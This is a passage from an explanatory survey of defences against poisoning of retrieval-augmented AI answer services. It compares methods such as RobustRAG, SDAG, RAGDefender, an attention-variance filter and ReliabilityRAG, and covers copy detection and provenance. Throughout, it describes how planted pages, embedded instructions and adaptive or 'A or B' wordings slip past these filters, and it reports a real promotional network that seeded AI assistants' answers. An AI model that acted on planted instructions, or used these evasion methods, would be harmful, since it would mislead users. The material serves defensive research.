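1. It retrieves K pages and forms every possible set of n pages. With K = 8 and n = 3, there are 56 sets.
2. It joins the embeddings of the pages in each set end to end and measures the angle between every pair of sets.
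3. It finds the set that has more than half of all the sets within the smallest angle. This set represents what most of the pages have in common.
4. It averages the embeddings of the three pages in that set, giving more weight to pages that match the question, and passes the result to the model.

The model then answers once. For closed models such as GPT-5-mini, which don't accept embeddings as input, Llama 3 8B first turns the average back into text.

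The table compares the two systems on Mistral 7B when one of eight pages came from PoisonedRAG. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was correct or matched the attacker's answer.

| Questions | Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | RobustRAG | 67% | 66% | 9% |
| Natural Questions | PRA-RAG | 60% | 62% | 1% |
| MS-MARCO | RobustRAG | 61% | 66% | 12% |
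| MS-MARCO | PRA-RAG | 57% | 63% | 1% |
| HotpotQA | RobustRAG | 57% | 56% | 24% |
| HotpotQA | PRA-RAG | 49% | 37% | 3% |

PRA-RAG stopped more attacks but was less likely to give the user a correct answer. On HotpotQA under attack, the difference was 19 points. With another model, Vicuna 7B, PRA-RAG did better on both measures, so which system is better seems to depend on the model.

PRA-RAG was also faster in these tests, taking about 6 seconds per question compared with 26 or 27 for RobustRAG. That comparison may be unfair to RobustRAG, because Xiang and colleagues had measured less than two seconds for short answers with the same model. PRA-RAG slows down quickly as the number of sets grows. With 16 pages it took about 68 seconds on Natural Questions, although testing only 200 randomly chosen sets reduced this to 11 seconds.

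PRA-RAG's guarantee is much weaker than RobustRAG's. It requires more than half of the sets to contain no planted page. With ε planted pages, this means

C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n pages from K. With one planted page out of eight, 35 of the 56 sets are clean. With two, only 20 are clean, and the guarantee fails. A simple vote among eight pages could survive three planted pages if the other five agreed.

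The proof also needs sets with a planted page to lie some distance from the clean ones. Tan and colleagues say they don't assume strict separation when they describe the attacker, but they say in their appendix that the method needs a margin to be sure of choosing clean pages. An attacker could try to remove that margin by wording a planted page almost identically to a clean one. For example, a page stating that B removes more lead than A shares nearly all its words with a page stating the opposite, so their embeddings may be very close.

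Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee limits how far an attacker can move the final embedding but doesn't show that the answer stays correct. For Mistral 7B on Natural Questions under PoisonedRAG, the average limit was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Two embeddings 90 degrees apart have no measured similarity, so a 70-degree limit rules out very little. The low attack success rates are better evidence for PRA-RAG than its proof, but they come from attacks not designed to defeat it.

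### Larger groups and extra model calls

A designer can recover some lost accuracy by putting several pages in each group, which gives the model more information for each answer. In one of Xiang and colleagues' tests on RealtimeQA, decoding aggregation lowered Mistral 7B's clean accuracy by seven points with one page per group but did not lower it with three.

Larger groups give each planted page more influence over the vote. Ten pages in groups of three make four groups, so one planted page can corrupt a quarter of the answers instead of a tenth. Two planted pages in different groups can corrupt half, and the vote can no longer guarantee that they will be outvoted. Putting all ten pages in one group is the same as ordinary retrieval.

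Retrieving more pages improved both accuracy and protection, but the benefit was small beyond about ten pages. Lower-ranked pages are less likely to contain the answer, so they add abstentions more often than votes.

With ten pages in separate groups, keyword aggregation needs eleven model calls, but the delay is less than elevenfold because each call covers only one page. On a single graphics processor, RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval. With one worked example in the prompt, a short answer took 0.44 seconds without the defence, 1.22 with keyword aggregation and 0.51 with decoding aggregation. The prompt and its examples must be sent with every page, so a long prompt adds more computation.

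### Answers that need several pages

Answering from each page separately works poorly for questions that no single page can answer. Suppose a user asks which water filter costs less per litre, and one page gives the price of a cartridge while another gives how many litres it lasts. The model can answer using both pages, but with only one it should reply "I don't know". A dishonest page that simply names one filter as cheaper could then provide the only vote.

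Choudhary and colleagues say that isolation fails on tasks of this kind, but the measured results are mixed. In Tan and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA without an attack, RobustRAG raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 55% to 57% and lowered Vicuna 7B's from 55% to 44%. Many of the questions may be easier than they look, because one page contains the answer or the model can supply part of it without the pages. But with Mistral 7B, attacks on RobustRAG succeeded about twice as often on HotpotQA as on MS-MARCO, as we would expect if honest pages often yielded no answer.

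Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into parts and voting on each part separately. For the filters, the service would ask for the price and lifetime of each cartridge and then do the arithmetic. This should work when the parts are obvious, but it multiplies the number of model calls, and every part must be right. If each of four parts independently had a 90% chance of being correct, the final answer would be correct about 66% of the time.

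Isolated answering should block most attacks in which a page looks harmless alone but produces a false answer when the model combines it with an honest page. Dahal and Xiong tried to create such attacks for 311 HotpotQA questions. With Llama 3 8B, only seven attacks depended on the combination, and with a 70-billion-parameter model, none did. Such attacks are too rare at present to be a strong reason for using isolated answering.

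### The filters: five votes to four

With one vote per page in the water filter example, the four independent tests lose 5–4 and the service recommends B.

The planted instruction on page 9 can affect only that page's vote. But the maker's figures get four votes, one from its own website and one from each of the three affiliates that repeat them.

B leads by one vote, so removing any page that favours B would produce a tie. A service that checked the margin would at least detect this, and could report that the sources disagree instead of recommending B.

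This check stops helping if B's maker recruits two more affiliates and their reviews push two of the independent tests out of the top ten. B then wins 7–2, a lead that would survive the removal of any four pages, and the answer is still wrong. Xiang and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to control most of the results from a trusted search engine. That is reasonable for subjects with a lot of independent coverage, but the invented Apollo-9 wristband had none. To answer the filter question correctly, the service would have to notice that the maker and its affiliates are repeating the same figures and count their pages as one vote.

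## Limiting one page's influence when all pages are read together

A service can also give the model all the pages at once and try to limit how much any one of them affects the answer, which takes less computation than isolated answering. It can stop the pages from influencing each other inside the model, or remove pages that look suspicious compared with the rest. These methods keep more of the pages' content than a vote would, but none has a proof like RobustRAG's.

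### Blocking attention between pages

In each layer, a language model updates every token's list of numbers by mixing in information from other tokens, a process called attention. The attention weights set how much each of those tokens contributes. In most chat models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so page 2 can draw on page 1 but not the reverse. The question and the answer usually come after the pages and can draw on all of them.

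*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) proposes Sparse Document Attention RAG (SDAG), a method that blocks attention between retrieved pages.

Suppose the input is the instruction "Answer", a page that reads "A wins", a page that reads "B wins", and the question "Which?", with one token per word. Each row of the table shows which tokens a given token can attend to. A cross marks a connection that an ordinary model allows but SDAG blocks.

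| Token | Answer | A | wins | B | wins | Which? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer (instruction) | ✓ | | | | | |
| A (page 1) | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| wins (page 1) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| B (page 2) | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | | |
| wins (page 2) | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Which? (question) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The words of the reply can attend to everything before them. In general, a token at position r can attend to a token at position c if c ≤ r and at least one of these conditions holds:

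- c is in the operator's instructions
- r is in the question or the reply
- r and c are in the same page

SDAG needs no training and no extra model calls. Because the reply still attends to every page, the model can combine facts from different pages. But for the same reason, SDAG doesn't limit how much of the reply's attention goes to a false page.

### SDAG against one false page

Dekel and colleagues took false pages from PoisonedRAG and counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared in the reply. Their main tests used 1,000 questions from each dataset. With Llama 8B, the E5 retriever, Natural Questions and one false page in five, SDAG reduced the attack success rate from 41% to 17% and raised accuracy from 33% to 37%. With one false page in ten, attack success fell from 36% to 10%. With the larger Llama 70B and one false page in five, attack success fell from 39% to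 18%.

SDAG's benefit is large, but its exact size is uncertain. The attack success rate with SDAG was 25% or 27%, instead of 17%, in two other experiments in the paper that appear to use the same Llama 8B setup. When a language model judged the replies, SDAG reduced the rate from 53% to 28%.

It is also unclear why SDAG works so well. Dekel and colleagues argue that ordinary attention lets a false page distort how the model represents the honest ones. But in their main tests the false page came last, so the honest pages couldn't attend to it even without SDAG. The benefit was about as large in that position (45% to 27%) as when the false page came first (42% to 28%), so something else must explain at least part of it. Perhaps a false page becomes more persuasive by picking up information from the honest pages before it.

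The researchers also tried two attacks that adapted to what the system retrieved or answered. In one, GPT-4o wrote a false page that overlapped heavily with the honest pages. In the other, it could revise the page to contradict SDAG's previous answer. These attacks succeeded 18% and 17% of the time, about as often as the ordinary attack. This is only weak evidence that SDAG would withstand a determined attacker, because the rewriting doesn't seem to have made the attack stronger.

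### The loss of clean accuracy

SDAG makes answers somewhat worse when nobody is attacking, probably because the model was trained without such gaps in its attention. Dekel and colleagues measured the decline on HotpotQA questions that need at least two pages, giving the model only the pages with the necessary facts.

| Model | Ordinary attention | SDAG | SDAG after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
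| Llama 8B | 78% | 71% | 92% |
| Qwen 7B | 78% | 75% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 73% | 80% |

The fine-tuning took three passes over 1,000 examples on a single graphics card and more than recovered the loss. But the comparison favors SDAG, because the training examples came from HotpotQA, like the test questions, and the models with ordinary attention did not get the same training. Llama's jump to 92% may come mostly from learning what HotpotQA answers look like. The figures also cover only questions without false pages, so they don't show whether the fine-tuned models still resist attacks.

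### Several false pages and RAGDefender

SDAG helps much less when several pages support the same false answer. Dekel and colleagues compared it with RAGDefender, a filter that removes pages unusually similar to each other. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 8B on Natural Questions, with accuracy in brackets.

| Defence | 1 false page in 5 | 2 in 10 | 3 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% (33%) | 47% (27%) | 55% (20%) |
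| SDAG | 17% (37%) | 24% (28%) | 43% (20%) |
| RAGDefender | 33% (28%) | 19% (35%) | 20% (38%) |
| Both | 17% (31%) | 12% (31%) | 14% (34%) |

With three false pages, SDAG stopped some attacks but didn't answer more questions correctly than an undefended system. Combining SDAG with RAGDefender stopped the most attacks, though RAGDefender alone was slightly more accurate.

Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, designed RAGDefender around the observation that pages planted for the same question tend to resemble each other. For questions that one page can answer, it works as follows:

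1. It sorts the pages into two groups according to their embeddings.
2. It picks the five most important words in the retrieved pages and counts the pages that contain more than half of them.
3. If more than half of the pages meet that test, it assumes that the larger group is false. Otherwise it assumes that the smaller one is. The size of the group is its estimate, n, of the number of false pages.
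4. It finds the n(n − 1)/2 most similar pairs of pages, or one pair if n is 1. Each page's score is the sum of the squared similarities of the pairs it belongs to.
5. It removes the n pages with the highest scores.

In an example from a talk by Kim and colleagues, three false pages name Marseille, Strasbourg and Toulouse as the capital of France, and a fourth page is about Paris. The false pages have similarities of around 0.3 with each other and at most 0.14 with the Paris page. RAGDefender estimates that there are three false pages. The three most similar pairs contain only those pages, so it removes them.

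Now suppose three honest pages name Paris as the capital and one false page names Marseille. The honest pages would share keywords and resemble each other, so the same steps would probably remove them and keep the false one. RAGDefender can therefore treat agreement between pages as evidence of an attack, even though voting relies on that agreement to choose an answer.

Kim and colleagues found that the filter lowered clean accuracy by at most 2%, but their test was unlikely to reveal this problem because no two honest pages gave the same answer. For Natural Questions, they paired one page containing the answer with four irrelevant ones. Dekel and colleagues used ordinary search results from Wikipedia, and RAGDefender still did well against two or three false pages.

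When only one page is false, RAGDefender examines a single pair of pages if its estimate is correct. It gives both pages the same score, even though at least one must be honest. This may be why accuracy fell from 33% to 28% when one page in five was false.

*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested RAGDefender with two planted pages in ten and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the answering model. RAGDefender reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 32% to 1% on Natural Questions and from 76% to 13% on HotpotQA. Planted instructions still succeeded about 20% of the time on both datasets.

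### Removing the page that draws the most attention

If one planted page overrides nine legitimate ones, the model's attention to that page is probably unusually high as it generates the reply. Choudhary and colleagues built the Attention-Variance Filter on this idea. They claim only that existing attacks tend to produce this pattern, not that attention measures how much a page caused the answer.

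Let A(i, j) be the attention that token i of the reply gives to token j of the input, averaged over all the model's layers and parallel attention calculations. The score for page t is

S(t) = Σᵢ Σⱼ A(i, j)

where i runs over the reply and j over the page. To prevent long pages from scoring higher because of their length, the filter can count only the five or ten tokens in each page that receive the most attention. It then converts the scores to percentages:

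share(t) = 100 × S(t) / (sum of the scores of all pages)

The procedure has four steps:

1. The model reads the pages and drafts a reply. The software reorders the pages by their share of attention, which reduces the advantage of pages near the end of the input.
2. The model drafts another reply, and the software calculates the shares and their variance.
3. If the variance is above 26.2, the software removes the page with the largest share.
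4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the variance is low enough or it has removed as many pages as the corruption budget allows.

The model then answers from the remaining pages. With a budget of one page in ten, this takes a few passes instead of one for each page.

Choudhary and colleagues measured the variance for clean search results with Llama 2 and set the threshold at the mean plus one standard deviation. If nine of ten pages receive equal attention, the variance exceeds the threshold when the tenth receives about a quarter of the total.

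The next table covers RealtimeQA with one planted page in ten, counting every token in each page. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's answer appeared in the reply.

| Model | Clean accuracy, before → after | Planted instructions succeeded, before → after | Planted evidence succeeded, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 72.0% → 64.0% | 26.6% → 2.4% | 23.4% → 8.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0% → 67.0% | 14.0% → 2.8% | 29.4% → 6.2% |
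| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 56.0% → 57.0% | 49.6% → 10.3% | 17.0% → 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% → 63.0% | 33.4% → 7.0% | 26.6% → 9.2% |

In the same tests, RobustRAG's keyword aggregation let through less planted evidence than the filter. The filter preserved 6 to 16 points more clean accuracy on the three smaller models, but about one point less on GPT-4o. The filter also became less effective as the number of planted pages grew. When four in ten pages were planted, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded about 33% of the time on the multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA.

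### When only one page has the answer

An honest page can also draw most of the attention if it is the only one that answers the question. Suppose a user asks whether either water filter has been recalled, and only one of ten retrieved pages reports a recall of filter A. A correct reply must rely on that page. If the page receives more than about a quarter of the attention, the attention filter removes it, and the user may hear that there is no known recall.

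Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their method assumes that at least two honest pages support the correct answer and that the honest pages agree.

The filter often removes honest pages. On Natural Questions with no attack, it removed at least one page from 36% of the result sets with both Mistral 7B and Llama 2. Mistral's accuracy fell from 62% to 58%, so most of these removals did little harm, presumably because other pages contained the same answer. But that average includes many well-covered facts. The loss could be much larger for breaking news, obscure products or a safety warning from a single laboratory, which may be when users most need a search.

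The service could check a page with a high score instead of deleting it. It could search again for the specific claim, or tell the user that the answer depends on one source. Choudhary and colleagues did not test this option, and it would delay answers to many ordinary questions.

### Attacks that spread the attention

Choudhary and colleagues tested the filter's limits with software that repeatedly rewrote a planted page to spread the model's attention more evenly across pages while keeping the false answer likely. Across 12 combinations of model, dataset and rewriting method, these adaptive attacks succeeded 10% to 35% of the time, averaging 22%.

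Each combination used only 20 questions, so 35% means seven successes. The researchers also favoured questions where earlier attacks had worked, which probably raised the rates. The attacker needed full access to the model and the exact honest pages, and the slowest attacks took about five hours per question.

However, later results suggest that evading the filter can take much less effort. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary PoisonedRAG pages still succeeded on 17% of Natural Questions and 49% of HotpotQA questions with the filter in place. Their own attack, designed to evade such filters, succeeded on 72% and 75% against this filter, and on 29% and 24% against RAGDefender. Once prepared, the attack needed at most 25 queries per question and no access to the model's internals.

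These tests used two planted pages in ten, while Choudhary and colleagues mostly used one. If Zhang and colleagues left the filter set to remove at most one page in ten, it could not have removed both. Even so, a designer should not rely on an attacker needing hours of computation.

### Who can use these defences

SDAG changes the attention mask, so only the model's developer or someone running an open model can use it.

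The Attention-Variance Filter needs attention weights, but they can come from a model other than the one that writes the answer. Choudhary and colleagues used attention scores from Mistral 7B to filter pages for GPT-4o. This worked fairly well in their tests, but it assumes that the same pages sway both models, and the operator has to run the extra model.

RAGDefender needs no access to the answering model and no graphics processor, so operators can use it if they can change the list of pages before the model reads it. However, Kim and colleagues note that products such as Windows Copilot don't allow custom filters. They found that RAGDefender took about 0.8 seconds per question and performed inconsistently when there were more than ten pages.

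None of the three defences reliably protects the answer to the original water filter question. SDAG still lets the reply attend to all five pages that favour B. The maker's figures appear on four pages, so the Attention-Variance Filter may find no single page that stands out. RAGDefender might remove those four because they resemble each other, but it might instead remove the four independent tests.

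## Cross-checking sources and discounting copies

To favour the four independent tests over the pages that repeat one company's figures, a service has to compare the pages' claims and trace each one to its origin. Software can compare claims fairly well by testing pairs of answers for contradictions. Tracing origins is harder, and most published defences don't attempt it.

### ReliabilityRAG: the largest set of pages that agree

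Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use isolated answering, as RobustRAG does, but only to decide which pages the model should read:

1. The model answers the question from each page alone. Software drops any page that yields "I don't know".
2. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one statement supports or contradicts another, compares every pair of answers. A pair counts as contradictory if the model puts the probability of a contradiction at 50% or more.
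3. Software draws a graph with a dot for each page and a line between every contradictory pair.
4. It finds the largest set of pages with no line between any two of them, which mathematicians call a maximum independent set.
5. If several sets tie for largest, it takes the one whose pages rank higher in the search results.
6. The model reads the pages in that set together and writes the answer.

In one of the researchers' examples, two of five pages are planted, and the set of pages 1, 2 and 3 ties with the set of pages 1, 2 and 5. The system keeps the first set because page 3 ranks above page 5. Twenty pages have about a million possible sets, and an ordinary computer can check them all in milliseconds.

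### What the guarantee requires

Suppose the contradiction test is perfect, so that honest pages never contradict each other and every planted page contradicts every honest one. Then any consistent set that includes a planted page contains only planted pages. If fewer than half the pages are planted, the largest consistent set is exactly the honest ones.

Real tests make mistakes. Let m be the number of honest pages, ε₁ the chance that the test wrongly reports a contradiction between two of them, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between an honest page and a planted page. Shen and colleagues assume that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the pages and that

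ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

for some μ between 0 and ½ and some δ between 0 and 1, where e is about 2.718. They prove that the chance of a planted page entering the chosen set then shrinks exponentially as the number of pages grows. With 15 pages, three of them planted, and μ set to ¼, the test may wrongly report about 2% of honest pairs as contradictory and miss just under 25% of real contradictions.

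The limit on false contradictions gets stricter as the list gets longer. With 40 honest pages, it is at most 1.25%. The NLI model in the experiments classifies about 91% of pairs correctly on a standard test. Some of its errors are not false contradictions, so its false contradiction rate could be lower than 9%, but it would have to be much lower to meet the limit.

The attacker's share may also be larger than it looks, because only pages that answer the question count. In the RealtimeQA data, 26% of the retrieved pages contained the correct answer word for word. If three honest pages out of ten answer the question and the attacker plants another that does, the attacker controls a quarter of the pages in the graph.

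Finally, the proof assumes that errors on different pairs are independent, but an attacker can cause many errors at once. If the right answer is A, a planted page can lead the model to reply "A or B". The test seldom detects a contradiction with "A", so the same trick works against every honest page. When Shen and colleagues tried this on Mistral 7B with the planted page ranked first, the page entered the chosen set for 72% of questions, compared with 61% for an ordinary planted instruction. Accuracy did not fall, apparently because the model usually preferred the plain answer in the honest pages, but an attacker could look for a more harmful wording.

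### Short and long answers

In the main tests, one of ten pages contained a planted instruction. The table shows how GPT-4o rated GPT-4o-mini's answers. The RealtimeQA figures are the share of answers judged correct, and the biography figures are average scores out of 100 for accuracy, relevance and coherence.

| Defence | RealtimeQA, no attack | RealtimeQA, attack at rank 1 | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, attack at rank 1 | Biographies, attack at rank 10 |
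|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 49% | 81 | 66 | 10 |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 80 | 78 | 79 |

RealtimeQA had only 100 questions, so the two-point difference under attack means very little. The advantage over RobustRAG is clearer without an attack, and clearest for biographies, where whole pages give the model more information than RobustRAG's keywords.

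Reading whole pages also means that if a planted page enters the chosen set, the model reads any instruction on it. In *RADAR*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) retested both systems with DeepSeek and counted an attack as successful if the system gave the attacker's answer. When the top-ranked of ten pages contained a planted instruction, ReliabilityRAG answered more RealtimeQA questions correctly than RobustRAG (69% to 64%), but the attack also succeeded about twice as often (15% to 7%). An operator who would rather give no answer than a planted one might still choose RobustRAG.

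Both systems took about 21 seconds per question in the retest, compared with two seconds without a defence. The contradiction test took a third of a second, and answering from each page separately took almost all the rest.

### Sampling from long lists

Fifty pages have too many possible sets to check. ReliabilityRAG instead draws 20 groups of two pages, has the model answer from each group, and builds the contradiction graph from those 20 answers. Higher-ranked pages are more likely to be drawn. In the tests, the weight of the page at rank i was proportional to 0.9^(i−1), so the top page had about 10% of the total weight, the page at rank 25 about 0.8%, and the page at rank 50 about 0.06%.

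If planted pages have a share η of the weight, a group of two pages contains none of them with probability (1 − η)². For η = 10%, that probability is 81%. Shen and colleagues calculate that there is then at most a 2.1% chance that fewer than half of the 20 groups contain no planted pages.

The top page had far more influence than this suggests, since the 61% above comes from this version of the system. The researchers note that many retrieved pages are irrelevant. When groups with no answer drop out, the planted page makes up a larger share of what remains. Mistral 7B's accuracy on RealtimeQA was 72% with no attack, 72% with an attack at rank 50 and 54% with an attack at rank 1. Sampling therefore works well if attackers can't reach the top of the results.

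### Five pages but two origins

In the water filter example, page 10 gives no answer and drops out. Pages 1 to 4, the independent tests, favour A and contradict pages 5 to 9, which favour B. The largest consistent set is therefore the five pages that favour B. Ranking the independent tests first makes no difference, because rank only breaks ties. The model then reads only those five pages, so its answer can't mention that four tests disagree.

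Four of the five pages rest on the maker's figures and so share one origin. The forum thread has another, so the five pages should count as two pieces of evidence. If the service counts origins instead of pages, the result changes from 5–4 for B to 4–2 for A.

Merging can help either side. If all four testers had reported measurements from the same laboratory, they would count once and B would lead 2–1. The user would then have one laboratory's results against a manufacturer's claim and some forum users' impressions, and no method of counting would show which deserves more trust.

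Merging similar pages is also less drastic than deleting them, which is what RAGDefender does. The service can still show the model one copy, so a mistaken merge loses votes but not much content.

### Why repeated claims matter

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 open models answer when sources conflict. Each prompt contained tables with different values for a fact about an invented subject, such as a person or product, and the researchers measured how the named sources changed the probability of each answer. Most models were more likely to give a value from a government source than one from a newspaper, and more likely to give either than one from a private individual or social media user.

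Repetition reversed this preference. When two tables from social media accounts opposed one from a government agency, every model favoured the social media claim. The researchers then varied how they presented that claim:

| Presentation of the social media claim | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two accounts | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same account | 30.0 points |
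| One table naming both accounts | 6.2 points |

The models responded mainly to seeing the text twice and hardly at all to the number of sources behind it. A service could therefore probably remove most of the effect by merging copies into one entry that lists every publisher. The result also suggests that models underweight real agreement when it appears in a single entry, so the service should count the origins itself.

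Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but often did not restore the original preference. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. This training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by 78% to 79% in two tests. All the experiments used short tables and a forced choice between answers. The researchers warn that duplicates are much harder to find in real text.

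*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect in retrieval. The study tested 432 combinations of settings, some with a second database that duplicated the first. On average, adding a second database moved the planted page 1.7 places down the ranking, but poisoning both databases moved it 1.6 places back up. The paper also reports that planted text had more influence over answers when it appeared in both. The clean database helped even though it contained no independent evidence, so duplication can strengthen true claims as easily as false ones.

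### A promotional network in practice

Companies already sell this kind of repetition. For *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) hired a Chinese GEO vendor to publish two articles promoting an invented company, then used the accounts that published them to trace a wider network. They found 3,755 accounts on three platforms. The 1,985 they analysed had published about 466,000 articles that they classified as paid promotion.

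The median account on the video platform Bilibili had nine followers, so the articles could hardly have been meant for human subscribers. About half of the Bilibili articles that reappeared under the same title on Baijiahao, Baidu's publishing platform, did so within an hour.

In October 2026 the researchers asked nine AI assistants for recommendations in product categories that the network promoted. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the 1,580 cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Counting every page that names the promoted client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. Some pages cited by ChatGPT met this broadest definition, but none met a narrower one.

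In a larger set of questions, 52% of answers named the network's client and 68% named a leading brand in the same category. Clients with more articles were no more likely to be named, so these figures don't show that the network caused the recommendations. Even so, a service can't assume the pages it cites were written independently.

One campaign used 188 accounts to publish 1,185 articles naming a bicycle brand, many of which ranked it as the "king" of a made-up hierarchy of manufacturers. Baidu's assistant Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs. In one of those runs, it cited an article from the network and a page on another site that contained the same 2,630-character passage, so a user who checked the citations would have found two pages that agreed. Google's AI Overviews did better, naming an established rival as king and attributing the brand's title to commercial promotion.

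Tang and colleagues recommend that assistants treat a coordinated group of pages as dependent evidence and merge copies before writing an answer. They did not test how much this would help.

### Finding copies from shared errors

Database researchers worked on this problem long before AI answer services existed. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) gives the basic idea that shared errors are much stronger evidence of copying than shared facts. Two accurate sources will often agree because both are correct, but two sources are unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

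*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) illustrates this with five sources on where database researchers work. Source 1 is always right, and sources 4 and 5 copy from source 3.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | MS |
| Dewitt | MSR | MSR | UWisc | UWisc | UWisc |
| Bernstein | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR |
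| Carey | UCI | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | UW | UW | UW |

A majority vote gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong. Sources 1 and 2 agree on three researchers, but they are right each time, so their agreement is weak evidence of copying. Sources 3, 4 and 5 share three errors, which is stronger evidence.

To measure the strength of this evidence, suppose two sources are right with probabilities A₁ and A₂, and each question has n equally likely wrong answers. If the sources are independent,

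P(same true answer) = A₁A₂

P(same false answer) = (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)/n

If source 2 instead copies a share c of its answers from source 1,

P(same true answer) = cA₁ + (1 − c)A₁A₂

P(same false answer) = c(1 − A₁) + (1 − c)(1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)/n

Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, each question has ten possible wrong answers, and a copying source takes 80% of its answers from the other. A shared true answer is then only 1.2 times as likely under copying as under independence, but a shared false answer is about 40 times as likely, so a few shared errors are enough to strongly suspect copying.

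Because the software doesn't know in advance which answers are wrong, it starts with a guess and repeatedly updates three estimates: which answers are true, how accurate each source is, and who copies from whom. Dong and colleagues stress that it must start looking for copying in the first round. Otherwise, a widely copied source can dominate the early votes, and its errors will look like true answers that the sources share.

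Suspected copies still get part of a vote, because a copier may have checked some answers or found them itself. The software goes through the sources in order. For each source, it multiplies together

1 − c × (probability of copying)

for every earlier source. Suppose it thinks that any two of the four pages with the maker's figures have a 90% chance of being linked, and c is again 80%. The maker's page gets 1 vote, and the affiliates get 0.28, 0.08 and 0.02. With the forum thread, B's total is about 2.4 votes against 4 for A.

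Dong and colleagues tested the method on the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for 1,263 books. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Simple voting found the right authors for 71% of those 100. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, and also accounting for source accuracy and the similarity between lists raised it to 89%.

The method needs far more data than one question provides. Most pairs of bookstores had too few books in common to compare, so the researchers looked for copying only in the 2,916 pairs that shared at least ten. Five pages that each answer "B" to a single question provide almost no evidence of copying. A service would have to compare many claims, either within long pages or across everything a site has published. Product reviews may be easier to check than most subjects because they contain exact measurements. Independent laboratories rarely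 get identical decimals, so pages that match to the last digit probably share an origin, even if nobody knows whether the figures are right.

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that looking for shared errors is ineffective at detecting copying from a good source, because there are few errors to find. This usually does little harm, since the copies are mostly true. But when a trusted news agency makes a mistake, every newspaper that reprints it may get a full vote. The survey adds that the basic method considers only direct copying, although several sites may copy from the same place or through intermediaries.

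### Finding copies from wording, ownership and links

Near-identical text is the easiest sign of copying to check. In the promotional network, 7.5% of the article titles that Tang and colleagues compared exactly matched a title on another account, and 14% had a near match. Comparing text will therefore catch some careless campaigns but miss many articles. Attackers can also easily reword copies with a language model, as in PoisonedRAG.

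Tang and colleagues identified network accounts by their behaviour, which is harder to disguise. They looked for three signs: promoting several clients, reusing another account's titles for the same client, or posting about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. In a sample of 72 hand-labelled accounts, 92% of the accounts this rule flagged belonged to the network, and it flagged 92% of the network's accounts. A platform could run this check, but an answer service that sees only ten pages usually lacks the posting history.

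Common ownership and links can also reveal where a claim came from. If all three affiliate reviews link to the maker's data sheet, the service can follow the links and attribute their figures to the maker. It should do this for each claim separately. A reviewer may copy the lead figure but measure the flow rate independently, and treating the whole page as a copy would discard that measurement.

If software merges any pages that share text, an attacker who knew this could also publish a page containing passages from two independent tests. The software might then link both tests to that page and count them as having one origin. A safer rule would require direct evidence that one tester used the other's results.

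### Signed provenance

A publisher could also state a document's source in a form that software can verify. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) proposes this for government document collections. Each document carries a digital fingerprint of its text, the name of its source, a date and a cryptographic signature. The system rejects documents with a missing or forged signature. By default, it also multiplies each document's relevance score by a trust factor, from 1.0 for legal texts to 0.1 for unknown sources.

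Patil tested the design on 500 Wikipedia passages and 63 attack documents, with simulated signatures. Checking signatures stopped every attack by outsiders, but insiders with a valid signature succeeded 8% of the time, the same as without a defence. A further check compared each new document with those already in the collection and flagged contradictions or a lack of support. With both checks, no attack using a newly added document succeeded, but insiders who altered an existing document succeeded 17.5% of the time.

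The second check also depends on the collection being mostly clean. When 5% of the documents were already poisoned, 5.7% of later attacks succeeded.

A signature proves who published a document and that nobody has changed it since, but not where the publisher got the information. An affiliate could validly sign a review that only repeats the maker's figures. To count origins, the service needs a record of where each figure came from, which it will rarely find on the open web. Signatures are more practical for a company's own documents, where the operator can refuse anything unsigned.

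### Giving some sources more weight

Counting origins treats an expert laboratory and an anonymous forum as equals. Dong and colleagues instead give a source with accuracy A a weight of

log(nA / (1 − A))

With only one possible wrong answer, a source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. One 90% source therefore outweighs five independent 60% sources, but not six.

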